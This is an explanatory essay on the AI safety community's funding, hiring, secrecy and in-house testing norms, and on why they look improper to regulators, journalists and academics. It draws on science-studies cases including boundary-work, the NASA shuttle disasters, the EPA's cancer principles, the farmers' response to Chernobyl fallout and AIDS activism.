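# How the AI safety community's norms fare under public and regulatory scrutiny

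## Who are the AI safety community, and which of its norms draw outside attention?

The AI safety community is a network of researchers, funders, online forums, nonprofit organisations and company staff working to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Its members largely know one another, and many worry most about human extinction. Their norms, the written and unwritten practices they expect of one another, include funding people they already know, keeping some findings private, and working at companies whose products they fear. Few outsiders cared about these norms while the community was small. It now has money and political influence, and some of its norms look strange or improper to the officials, journalists and voters who have begun to notice them.

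Friendships and romances between AI safety funders, researchers and company staff create the appearance of a conflict of interest, which is a personal or financial tie that could bias someone's judgement, whether or not it does. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that people generally seem to handle these ties in good faith. The appearance of a conflict can still reduce trust in the community, but it does not prove that anyone broke a rule, and a rule can be broken without harming anyone.

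### Origins, money and spread

The community grew out of the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. Yudkowsky wrote about the danger of a machine that could keep improving itself, as well as a long work of Harry Potter fan fiction. Many prominent researchers say these writings led them to enter the field. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom described a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which destroys humanity because people are in the way or made of useful material. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a research centre on the problem at the University of California, Berkeley. Most academics still stayed away. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, told Transformer that people were suspicious of the field in the way they are of someone recruiting for a religion.

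Members of the AI safety community have built their own places to publish. The main one is LessWrong, a forum for people interested in improving their reasoning, who call themselves rationalists. Its moderators read each newcomer's first contribution, according to *From Paperclips to Bombs*, and users then vote posts up or down. The AI Alignment Forum, an offshoot for research on making AI act in accordance with human values, is harder to join. Authors must first win the trust of existing members, even if they work on alignment for a living. Members prefer forums to journals partly for speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world".

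Effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good, brought money and recruits to AI safety. It dates from 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Early favourites included malaria nets and deworming pills. Some effective altruists then adopted longtermism, the view that protecting people who will live in the far future is a key moral priority. Longtermists consider extinction far worse than other disasters because it also prevents every later life, so AI became a higher priority.

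The best-known funder is Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy. By Transformer's count, it has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI. (It is also Transformer's main funder, so Transformer's critique of the network comes from inside it.) Smaller funds have closer ties to the researchers. The Long-Term Future Fund's *July 2021* report, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, lists $982,469 in grants to 18 recipients and, separately, $675,000 received from the technology investor Jaan Tallinn. Two of the five people who signed the report, Adam Gleave and Evan Hubinger, were AI safety researchers. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX was briefly another large source of funding, until it went bankrupt in 2022.

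From there members moved into companies, universities and government. Paul Christiano left OpenAI, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose roughly twentyfold in three years. Jacob Metcalf, a researcher critical of the movement, says in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) that effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in the US Congress. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a 2026 sociology paper, maps who publishes with whom and finds that people with both academic and company credentials keep the two groups connected.

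### Is it one community?

Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat and colleagues (2024), in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, argue that it is. The team began work in 2022, as FTX's money was arriving. Ahmed said on the philosophy podcast Overthink, in the episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, that they started with FTX's grant-making fund to find out who worked on AI safety at all. They then examined four sites: online community-building (web forums and careers advice), AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, calls the result an ethnography, a study that describes a group by closely observing its practices. A second project by the same team, announced by Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, looked at alignment researchers'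 daily work.

Ahmed and colleagues' central claim is that the circles around effective altruism, longtermism and extinction risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. The paper opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, and takes a job building language models at a technology company, while spending evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. By then the community has shaped the student's moral outlook, career and sense of what counts as good research. Ahmed and colleagues argue that recruitment and research reinforce each other, and that members across industry, universities and policy bodies carry the shared ideas into public debate. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* draws on their account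 to identify two weaknesses in the community: a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk of intellectual monoculture.

The study makes a stronger case that the community shares institutions than that it shares opinions. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked people in the field, in 17 interviews, to answer from their own view of the world rather than defer to others, and found more division than an outsider might infer. Members also disagree in public. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the rush into mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) "misguided" and blamed it on the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. His criticism reflects a real disagreement, but it is also a complaint that a few funders and executives set the agenda, which is close to what Ahmed and colleagues say.

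The paper appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), a special issue of First Monday that Metcalf edited with Jenna Burrell. The editors sought out papers on power in AI that had struggled to find a publisher. Metcalf told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had found some of them too negative, or too quick to generalise about people. The paper's authors are critics, then, and a member of the community would probably describe the same forums and prizes more warmly. But the label "epistemic community" is not itself a criticism. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) had already applied it, with evident approval, to AI researchers in general, and named access to top decision-makers as one source of their influence.

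### Effective altruism and AI safety

Outsiders often treat effective altruism (EA) and AI safety as one thing. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, a Fortune article, Forlini and Nolan (2026) cite a 2024 survey to describe the EA movement as 68.8% male, 75% white, 70% left-leaning and 32.4 years old on average. Fortune credits the survey to the Effective Altruism Forum, where the results appeared, but the research organisation Rethink Priorities runs it (Rethink Priorities, *EA Survey 2024*). The 2,078 respondents chose to take part, and nobody knows how well they represent the movement. The figures describe effective altruists and cannot be treated as a census of AI safety researchers.

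The AI safety community overlaps heavily with effective altruism because effective altruists took up AI risk early, when few others would pay for work on it. They dominate AI safety funding but provide only a small share of the world's spending on global health. Forlini explains that many also went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believed AI could either greatly benefit humanity or destroy it.

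Still, many effective altruists care more about another cause. In the 2024 survey, about 70% of respondents called AI risk a top or near-top priority, and about 70% said the same of global health and poverty. Conversely, Ahmed told Overthink that many people who work on AI safety do not call themselves effective altruists or believe in longtermism. Some wore the movement's branded clothing but told her they just liked the community. The survey also bears on how the group deals with outsiders, since respondents leaned slightly against deferring to mainstream experts on most topics, and those who ranked AI risk highly tended to lean further that way.

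### The norms

Six norms attract most of the outside attention, and each of them solves a practical problem for members.

- Funding and hiring people one knows. The field had few workers for close to a decade, and checking strangers takes time that members feel they do not have. Alex Altair, an independent researcher choosing people for a new team, described the reaction to an unknown applicant as "now I have to vet you".
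- Favouring the "value-aligned". Nobody has defined the term closely, but it means roughly people who share the movement's goals and its style of reasoning. A team that agrees on first principles need not argue about them every week, and a donor can expect it to stick to the purpose of a grant.
- Withholding hazardous work. Some true information could help someone do harm if it spread, such as a method for getting a model to assist with a biological weapon. Members call this an information hazard, and they hold it back because nobody can unpublish it.
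- Working inside frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable models. Outside them a researcher may have neither the newest models nor the computing power to study them, and members hope to steer the companies from within. Some insiders have turned against the norm: *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers did a great deal to make AI more powerful.
- Stating a personal probability of extinction. A number shows how far two people disagree and whether the risk deserves a career. It also answers the charge that members are multiplying a minuscule chance by enormous stakes. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *AI safety* cites a survey of 700 machine-learning researchers whose median estimate for an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, was 5%.
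- Testing dangerous models in-house. Handing an unreleased model to strangers could leak it, and a company's own staff can start at once. Transformer describes the companies as "checking their own homework", and concedes that the arrangement helps research move quickly.

### Legitimacy and the outside audiences

These reasons may satisfy members but not outsiders. Outsiders can grant or refuse legitimacy, the general belief among those affected that a body or practice is proper and entitled to its influence. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) divides it into three kinds. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, moral legitimacy on its belief that the practice is right, and cognitive legitimacy on the practice being easy to understand or so familiar that nobody questions it. The scheme is still in use. *Microlevel Judgments of Organizational Legitimacy* (Thaler et al.,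 2026) treats legitimacy as the means by which organisations win support and the resources they need to survive.

In-house testing may have pragmatic legitimacy with a business customer, who gets a useful product sooner because of it. Moral legitimacy does not depend on what the person judging stands to gain, so a legislator who thinks no company should grade itself will refuse it even if the tests are good and the product's price is lower. Cognitive legitimacy is also difficult to get, because most people have a rough idea of what a bank's auditor does, but few understand what a company is doing when it orders its own model to attempt a cyberattack. Peer review and long training give universities some of this legitimacy because the public recognises these procedures, slow as they are. Transformer argues that when AI safety researchers left those procedures behind, they also gave up the legitimacy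 that came with them.

These audiences have different powers. Legislators can write new rules, and regulators can demand documents, impose fines and in some places keep a product off the market. A government can also withhold contracts or publicly attack a group, as US officials did to effective altruism in September 2026. Courts can compel testimony, obtain private messages and award damages, but only after someone brings a case, and they judge whether a practice broke a rule. Journalists have none of these powers, but they can report on a practice simply because it looks bad, and their stories may start an inquiry that a regulator or court later finishes.

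Academics outside the community control journals, university posts and much of the scientific reputation that officials rely on. They also try to separate real science from work they want excluded, which the sociologist Thomas Gieryn called boundary-work. Researchers in AI ethics, who concentrate on present harms such as biased hiring software and wrongful arrests from face recognition, work in the field closest to AI safety and are among its sharpest critics. Across more than 6,000 papers, researchers in each field mostly collaborated within their own field, and the links between the two were fragile.

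The general public can vote, protest and boycott. Many people who dislike AI have never heard of LessWrong and have no obligation to the AI safety community. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a technical group that warned of extinction before it had built a broad coalition to turn public anger into political action.

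## Why can a practice look normal inside a group and wrong outside it?

Members of a group and outsiders can agree on the facts about a practice but disagree about whether it is proper. Science studies, the field that examines how scientists work and gain authority, has several explanations for this. One is Thomas Gieryn's theory of boundary-work, which describes how people distinguish real science from other activities.

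### How scientists draw the line

Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, started from philosophers' failure to settle what makes science different from other ways of producing knowledge. Karl Popper had proposed that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation could prove it wrong. The sociologist Robert Merton had pointed to social norms such as organised scepticism. By the early 1980s many scholars had given up on such answers, because each proposed feature was also found in activities that nobody calls science, or was missing from what scientists did in practice.

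Yet people distinguish science from non-science every day. Schools teach chemistry but not alchemy, and the US National Science Foundation funds some physicists but no psychics. Salaries, grants and public belief depend on who counts as a scientist. Gieryn therefore studied how scientists describe science to the public and to politicians, instead of looking for its true definition. He found that their descriptions change depending on which rival they face and what they need.

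His first example is John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in London when Victorian Britain had few paid posts for scientists. The Church had power over education and claimed authority over natural events. When the Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid in 1871, clergymen credited the nation's prayers. Tyndall backed a proposal to test prayer by having the country pray for one hospital and comparing its death rates before and after. Nobody ran the experiment, but in the furious debate over the proposal, Tyndall presented science as useful and empirical, and religion as dogmatic and emotional.

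Engineers were a different kind of obstacle, because many Britons believed that self-taught mechanics had driven the Industrial Revolution without scientists' help and so saw little reason to pay for research. Against the engineers, Tyndall described science in almost the opposite way, as theoretical because it went beyond observed facts to hidden causes, and as pure because scientists, unlike mechanics, wanted knowledge rather than money. Gieryn calls this use of boundary-work "expansion", in which a profession tries to extend its authority into territory that another one holds.

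Gieryn uses the word "monopoly" for cases in which one group keeps authority and jobs to itself by labelling its competitors amateurs or pseudoscientists. One case is the dispute in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh between anatomists and phrenologists, who also called themselves scientists. Phrenologists held that the brain consists of separate organs for traits such as benevolence or combativeness, and that bumps on the skull reveal each organ's size. Their leading Scottish advocate, George Combe, invited audiences to check this for themselves. The anatomists replied that only trained specialists could judge claims about the brain, and argued that Combe's religious and political aims had corrupted his judgement. The anatomists won. Edinburgh University refused Combe its chair of logic, and the Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely let phrenology onto its programme. Respectable psychology later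 adopted some phrenological ideas, but the phrenologists remained excluded.

Scientists who have won public money also want to keep the government from controlling their work. Gieryn calls this goal protection of autonomy. In 1982 the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union was building weapons with American research, and the Defense Department blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at an engineering conference in San Diego. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, argued that the government should leave university research alone because universities produce basic knowledge and the Soviets got their technology elsewhere, for example through espionage and equipment purchases. But the panel also argued that America's technological lead depends on this same research, and hinted that it deserved more money. The panel therefore counted technology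 as part of science when it discussed funding but not when it discussed blame. Gieryn adds that the two claims need not contradict each other, since basic knowledge can turn into weapons years later.

Such flexibility works as long as each audience hears only the version meant for it. A legislator who voted to fund research because it promised new technology may feel misled on learning that the scientists also called it too abstract to need controls. The scientists may believe both statements and see nothing to apologise for.

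### What expert bodies keep backstage

Gieryn studied what scientists say in public, while the sociologist Stephen Hilgartner also examined what they keep private. Hilgartner's *Science on Stage* (2000) borrows the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea that people manage the impression they make much as actors do, and prepare it out of the audience's sight. Hilgartner compared three National Academy of Sciences reports on diet and health. One was very influential, critics largely discredited another, and the academy cancelled the third before publication.

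Hilgartner's *Enter advisers, stage left, with facts* (2000), a short account of the book, explains how the academy controls what the public sees. Its committees deliberate in confidence and then publish a report that presents a single view. The academy also publishes descriptions of its private work that portray disinterested people following impersonal procedures. Sometimes an insider leaks the details, and critics use them to allege bias.

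Anyone who has served on a committee expects arguing, bargaining and redrafting. These look bad in a leak partly because the official description left them out. A body that admits in advance that its members quarrel and have a stake in the outcome gives a leaker less to reveal, although people may defer to it less in the meantime.

Opening meetings to outsiders does not remove the problem, because members may take their sensitive conversations elsewhere, as Hilgartner points out. He is equally critical of the assumption that only closed discussion can produce independent advice. Every advisory body controls information somehow, so he recommends asking how a particular arrangement divides that control between the experts and their audience.

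### How exceptions became normal at NASA

Hilgartner's experts know they are hiding something, but a group can also stop noticing that a practice needs explaining, as the sociologist Diane Vaughan found at NASA. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to hold back hot gas in a booster rocket. Engineers at the company that built the boosters had advised against launching below 53°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle took off at 36°F.

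Vaughan set out to write about misconduct at NASA. A presidential commission had found evidence of mismanagement, and the press had reported that managers broke safety rules to keep to a schedule. Months into studying the records, she realised that the violations she thought she had found were "actions completely consistent with NASA rules", as she told Davies (1996) in *Risk in the rules*.

Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996, reissued 2015) traces the decisions back over years of earlier flights. Whenever a joint between booster sections behaved worse than its designers had expected, engineers formally acknowledged the danger, reviewed the evidence and recorded the risk as acceptable. The shuttle then flew again and came back. When the next problem appeared, they compared it with what they had accepted last time instead of the original standard, so the limit moved a little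 further each time. Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* recounts that NASA even waived its O-ring requirements so that it could keep flying without redesigning the joint. Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance, in which conduct that an outsider would find plainly deviant gradually becomes ordinary to the people involved.

NASA's engineers and managers thought a dangerous design was an acceptable risk. Seven people died even though, on Vaughan's account, the managers had followed their own procedures. The commission mistook an error of judgment for dishonesty, partly because its members did not understand the language that NASA's managers used.

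In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because foam from the fuel tank had damaged a wing during launch. Foam had come loose on earlier flights, and NASA had grown used to it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003), a chapter of the official report, applied the phrase "normalization of deviance" to both the Challenger and Columbia accidents. Vaughan wrote most of that chapter, as *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes, so it was not an independent endorsement of her theory. The Columbia accident itself is better evidence, because the same agency again came to treat a warning sign as routine, 17 years after Challenger and with a different part of the shuttle.

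Still, researchers studied both cases because they ended in disaster. Engineers working on any new machine learn by running it and fixing what goes wrong, and many of the anomalies they accept never hurt anyone. Normalisation can explain why insiders stop worrying about a risk, but outsiders cannot use it to identify which accepted risks are deadly.

The same process can happen in grantmaking. A funder might make a grant to a friend because the field has few other candidates. If the grant goes well, it becomes the precedent for the next one. Years later, the field may have many qualified candidates the funder doesn't know, but nothing has prompted anyone to ask whether the original reason still holds.

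### Where science ends and policy begins

Outsiders who examine a technical group must decide which questions belong to experts. Sheila Jasanoff, a science and technology studies scholar, has shown how much regulators and scientists fight over this. *Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA* (Jasanoff, 1992) follows the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) as it tried to work out which chemicals cause cancer. The law required the agency to act before it had proof of harm in people. It relied mainly on animal tests, and needed assumptions to estimate the risk to humans at low doses from the effects on rats at high doses.

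In 1972 the EPA set out its approach in seven "cancer principles". When Velsicol, a pesticide manufacturer, wanted the National Academy of Sciences to review the principles, the EPA stressed that they were policy rather than science. But when the EPA moved to ban two of Velsicol's pesticides, it asked the judge to accept the same principles as facts.

Others were no more consistent. In 1983 a National Research Council committee advised agencies to keep risk assessment separate from decisions about what to do, but conceded in the same report that policy considerations inevitably affect the assessment. The White House budget office, which wanted lighter regulation, went further and said there was no accepted scientific basis for applying animal results to people. By the mid-1980s the sides in the scientific argument closely resembled the sides in environmental politics.

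Explaining its reasoning did not protect the EPA from challenges, because every assumption it wrote down gave opponents something to dispute. *Contested boundaries in policy-relevant science* (Jasanoff, 1987) describes how rule-making takes scientific claims apart and exposes their weak points. The seven principles had become 17 by 1975, and a White House science office listed 31 in 1985, but the disputes continued.

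Approval from outside scientists worked better if they looked impartial. In 1981 the EPA caused an uproar when it defended its lenient policy on formaldehyde by citing a panel of mostly industry experts and EPA staff. In 1986 its Science Advisory Board approved a new version of the cancer guidelines. With that approval and help from a powerful committee in Congress, the EPA fought off the budget office's attempt to rewrite them. In 1990 a committee of the same board ranked environmental risks and said openly that subjective values would always affect such rankings. Many people still saw the report as scientific, largely because an independent body had produced it.

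A group under scrutiny that publishes its reasons may lose credibility before it gains any. A respected outsider's endorsement may do more for the group's credibility than the reasons do. That endorsement may also reassure the public about a judgement that is mostly political.

### AI safety against AI ethics

Similar contests take place inside AI research. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking companies to pause training the most powerful AI systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers who work to limit the harms of AI sharply criticized the letter, saying that it dwelt on speculative dangers and disregarded the harm the industry was already doing.

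*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) collects what AI ethics and AI safety researchers say about each other. Ethics researchers have called the safety camp pseudo-religious and too uniform to represent the rest of society. Safety researchers have dismissed the ethicists' concerns as "pet issues" and fear that working only on present harms would be like rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic.

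Even the fields' names set boundaries between them. Using "safety" only for extinction risk implies that someone the police mistreat because of a biased system has no safety problem, while using "ethics" only for bias and fairness overlooks that longtermism is itself a position in moral philosophy. Bristow and colleagues warn that the two camps are stereotypes. Many people fit neither, and both camps support many of the same regulations.

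Several studies have since measured how far apart AI safety and AI ethics research are. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined co-authorship at 12 major conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties were between people in the same category. Only 16.9% of safety and ethics researchers were linked to each other by a chain of five co-authorships, compared with the 21.5% expected by chance.

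Some of Roytburg and Miller's other figures suggest a weaker divide. Of the authors with at least two papers, 51% counted as "mixed" because their work contained keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the links between the fields depend on a few people, because the best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. But when they shuffled the two labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific authors connect the whole network, whatever they work on, so the 88.1% figure is little evidence of a divide.

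In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) gathered 3,555 papers, about half from AI safety and half from AI ethics, and had an AI model score how seriously each one dealt with the other field. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. Of the 163 others, 72 placed the two fields' concerns side by side, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 attacked the other field's outlook. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to attack. They were also more likely to ignore the other field, as 75% never mentioned AI safety, while 60% of safety papers never mentioned AI ethics.

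Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define "disengaged" as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scoring cannot detect a refusal. A paper on making image recognition more robust would count as disengaged simply because it had no reason to discuss discrimination. The scores are also somewhat uncertain. The researchers checked 272 papers by hand, and their scores at first agreed only modestly with the model's. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores.

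AI safety and AI ethics researchers also differ over methods. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers across both fields and interviewed 17. Technical researchers tended to place less value on studies of human subjects and to collaborate less across disciplines. Most participants were recruited through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, so the gap across the two fields as a whole may well be larger.

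The studies give good evidence that the two fields work separately, but only weak evidence that they are hostile to each other. Open attacks are rare in research papers but easy to find in open letters, the press and social media. Gieryn's theory would predict this, since boundary-work is aimed at the people who grant authority and money. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use "boundary-work" to describe arguments about who does "real" safety or "serious" ethics and whose problems deserve funding.

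Separation between research communities also affects how they see each other's norms. A safety researcher who posts findings on a forum before any journal has reviewed them is following their community's custom, but an ethics researcher may think they are avoiding peer review. If neither reads the other's work, the safety researcher may first read this objection in a newspaper.

### Can boundary-work tell good experts from bad?

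A sceptic may reply that if every line between science and non-science is a bid for money or status, nobody has grounds to prefer anatomy to phrenology. Some science studies writing invites this objection. An abstract on STS Infrastructures, a science studies website, attributes the difference between science and non-science to "contingent circumstances and strategic behavior". In *Cultural Boundaries of Science* (1998), Gieryn also examined later disputes over cold fusion and organic farming, and still found no stable criteria that separate science from non-science.

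Gieryn's 1983 paper gives part of the answer. He denied that Tyndall, the anatomists or the academy's panel had acted in bad faith. Science is both practical and theoretical, so Tyndall could honestly stress either side. Gieryn wrote that anyone who treats such descriptions as mere inventions would have to imagine a very gullible public and very cynical scientists.

That defends the scientists' sincerity, but sincere experts can still be wrong. The Edinburgh dispute suggests a better answer. Combe claimed that a part of the brain called the cerebellum controls sexual activity and is larger in men than in women. The philosopher William Hamilton took measurements and found the opposite. Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science to which exact measurements did not apply. The anatomists had selfish reasons to exclude Combe, but this exchange still counts against phrenology, and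 they were right about the brain.

Boundary-work therefore explains why people draw a line, but not whether they drew it in the right place. People can still test a particular claim even though no single test separates all science from all non-science. Both sides in AI disputes can forget this, as when a critic treats evidence that secrecy suits an AI company's interests as proof that the secrecy is unnecessary, or when a safety researcher dismisses a complaint as boundary-work without answering it.

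### From useful habit to public dispute

The findings of these works can be combined into a rough sequence from a group's habit to a public dispute, though no single work describes all of it.

1. A group adopts a practice because it solves a problem, such as choosing colleagues quickly when few people know the field.
2. Nothing visibly goes wrong. Members repeat the practice and compare each new case with the last one, as NASA's engineers did, until the original reason drops out of sight.
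3. The group seeks money, authority or independence. It describes itself to outsiders in terms that help, and leaves out the untidy parts.
4. An accident, a leak or the group's growing power gives outsiders a reason to look closely.
5. They compare the practice with their own rules and with the group's description of itself. A gap looks like misconduct, whether or not anyone broke a rule.
6. Members say that outsiders lack the knowledge to judge, and outsiders say that the question was never purely technical. By now they are arguing about who should decide, and the approval of a body that both sides respect may do more to settle the matter than further explanation from the group.

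A dispute can stop at any of these steps, and some practices never cause one. The timing of harm also varies. At NASA, harm came before the public argument, but a practice may reach the last step without having hurt anyone.

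## How do outsiders decide which experts to believe?

Most people cannot check an expert's argument. A parent deciding about a vaccine has no laboratory, and a legislator voting on an AI bill cannot rerun a company's tests. They have to judge the expert instead, by asking whether that person has been right before, has something to gain, or admits mistakes. Sheep farmers in northern England and AIDS activists in the United States both judged experts this way, and both noticed things the experts had missed. Yet experts often take being judged this way as a sign that people have failed to understand the science.

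### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

In May 1986, rain washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. Farmers there graze sheep on the open hillsides and must sell their lambs by autumn, before the scarce valley grass runs out. *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), by the sociologist Brian Wynne, draws on long interviews with these farmers about the advice they got from government scientists.

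The scientists first said the fallout would have no effect. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in several parts of Britain, including about 500 farms in Cumbria, and the scientists said the ban would last about three weeks. Three weeks later the government extended it indefinitely, though for a smaller area. By September the ban covered 150 Cumbrian farms, and it was still in place there when Wynne wrote. Farmers could sell contaminated lambs if they marked them, but marked lambs sold at very low prices. The scientists advised waiting because they expected the contamination to fall soon. It stayed high, and farmers who had waited lost their compensation because they had not sold in time.

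The prediction failed because scientists had based it on studies of alkaline clay, which binds caesium so tightly that plants cannot absorb it. The fells are acid peat, where caesium stays mobile, so the grass took it up, the sheep ate the grass, and the caesium kept circulating. The scientists took about two years to work this out, and the farmers noticed that nobody admitted to a serious mistake.

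The farmers also noticed how little the scientists knew about sheep. Officials advised keeping lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass, which one farmer said would turn to desert within days. Another official expected sheep to eat straw. In one experiment, scientists spread bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on plots of fell and fenced sheep inside them. The farmers warned that the sheep were used to roaming and would lose condition in a pen, which would spoil the results. The scientists ignored the warning and later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

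Many farmers doubted that the caesium had come from Chernobyl. The worst contamination lay close to Sellafield, a nuclear complex formerly called Windscale, where a reactor fire in 1957 had spread caesium over much the same hills. Scientists said they could rule Sellafield out by comparing two forms of caesium. Caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137, so old material has relatively little of it. The ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 was about ten to one in typical Sellafield material and two to one in fresh Chernobyl fallout.

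When Wynne asked sceptical farmers why they rejected this, many talked about the secrecy around the 1957 fire. Wynne later realised that this answered his question, because the farmers were explaining why they would not take the authorities' word. Scientists later conceded that only about half of the caesium was from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

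The farmers were partly right, but some of their reasoning was weak. One pointed out that steam from Sellafield's cooling towers hit the fells just where the contamination was worst, which could have been a coincidence. Some believed the scientists had known the truth all along, while others thought the scientists were too arrogant to see their own ignorance. A history of secrecy is a good reason to doubt an official statement, but it doesn't prove that the opposite is true.

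Wynne listed seven criteria by which laypeople judge science. They ask whether its predictions work, and whether its claims and field methods take account of what other people know. They notice whether scientists speak in a way they recognise, for example about uncertainty, which hill farmers live with every year. They also consider whether the scientists accept criticism, which institutions those scientists belong to, and whether the case connects with earlier ones in their own lives.

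Wynne interpreted these criteria as the farmers' defence of their identity as skilled specialists. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a review in Times Higher Education, was sceptical of this interpretation. The scientists had been confidently wrong twice in about two months, which is a simpler explanation for much of the distrust. But that cannot explain why farmers who blamed Sellafield in private refused to say so to reporters. Many had relatives and neighbours who worked there, and did not want to turn on them. An official who mistook their silence for trust would have thought their later anger very sudden.

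### AIDS activists and drug trials

The Cumbrian farmers had useful knowledge but could not get the scientists to use it. AIDS activists in the United States had more success, and *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Steven Epstein, 1995) examines how. In the mid-1980s people with AIDS had hardly any treatments, and often the only legal way to get a promising drug was to join a clinical trial. The activists first attacked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approving drugs too slowly. Then they realised there were few drugs to approve, and turned to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which ran the publicly funded trials.

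Demonstrations of more than 1,000 people at the FDA in 1988 and the NIH in 1990 got officials' attention, but the activists had to learn the science before they could negotiate the entry rules of a trial. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film and was writing film scripts, stayed up one night listing the words he did not know, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for other activists. The virologist Douglas Richman recalled that he would have punished a medical student for the errors in Harrington's first talk to researchers, but he later came to regard Harrington as an important contributor.

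The activists also presented themselves as the voice of patients. Researchers had a practical reason to listen, because they needed patients to enrol and follow the rules. The activists combined moral arguments with scientific ones. Early trials had enrolled mostly middle-class white men. The activists said that everyone affected deserved a chance at the drugs, and that doctors could learn little about other patients from a trial on such a narrow group.

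Finally, the AIDS activists joined an existing dispute among doctors about how to run trials. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, a Yale professor of medicine, had distinguished "fastidious" trials, which use very similar patients to rule out other explanations for the result, from "pragmatic" ones, which study the varied patients doctors treat. The activists backed the pragmatic side. Terry Sutton, who feared going blind from an AIDS-related infection, could not join a trial because he had already taken another drug for it. Strict rules also damaged the data they were supposed to protect, since desperate patients lied to get into trials or secretly took other medicines.

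Researchers changed some trials to admit a wider range of patients and let them take other medicines. Activists became full voting members of the NIH committees that oversee AIDS drug development. Epstein attributes this to the activists' social advantages as well as their arguments. They had allies among doctors and statisticians, and many were well-educated, middle-class white men from communities with money and existing organisations. The Cumbrian farmers had few of these advantages, although their knowledge was just as relevant.

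Success also divided the AIDS movement into what another scholar called "lay expert" and "lay lay" activists. As hopes of a quick cure faded, some of the lay experts came to support the stricter trials they had once opposed, and other activists accused them of losing touch. One former activist, by then finishing medical school, told Epstein, "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists." When an expert body admits a few outsiders, they may after some years think much as its other members do.

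### Who counts as an expert?

Sociologists had shown that people without scientific credentials, such as farmers and patients, can know things that scientists do not. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Harry Collins and Robert Evans (2002) argue against concluding from this that everyone should have a say in technical decisions. Sociologists had not said where expertise stops, which Collins and Evans call the "Problem of Extension".

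Collins and Evans reject the phrase "lay expertise" because it suggests that anybody might have such expertise. The farmers were a small group of experts without certificates. A Londoner who ate lamb had an interest in its safety but no special knowledge of fells or caesium. Collins and Evans would still give that Londoner a say as a citizen, but would keep political rights separate from the authority that comes with expertise.

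They also distinguish two levels of skill. Contributory expertise is knowing enough to add to a field's work, and interactional expertise is knowing enough to discuss that work usefully with the people who do it. The farmers could contribute to the study of sheep on contaminated hills without learning any radiochemistry, as long as the scientists learned enough about hill farming to understand them. The scientists would not do this, and a go-between such as a Greenpeace scientist might have helped, whereas the AIDS activists learned the researchers' language themselves.

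On this theory, scientists outside their own specialty count as members of the public, so a Nobel prize in chemistry gives its winner no special standing on AI.

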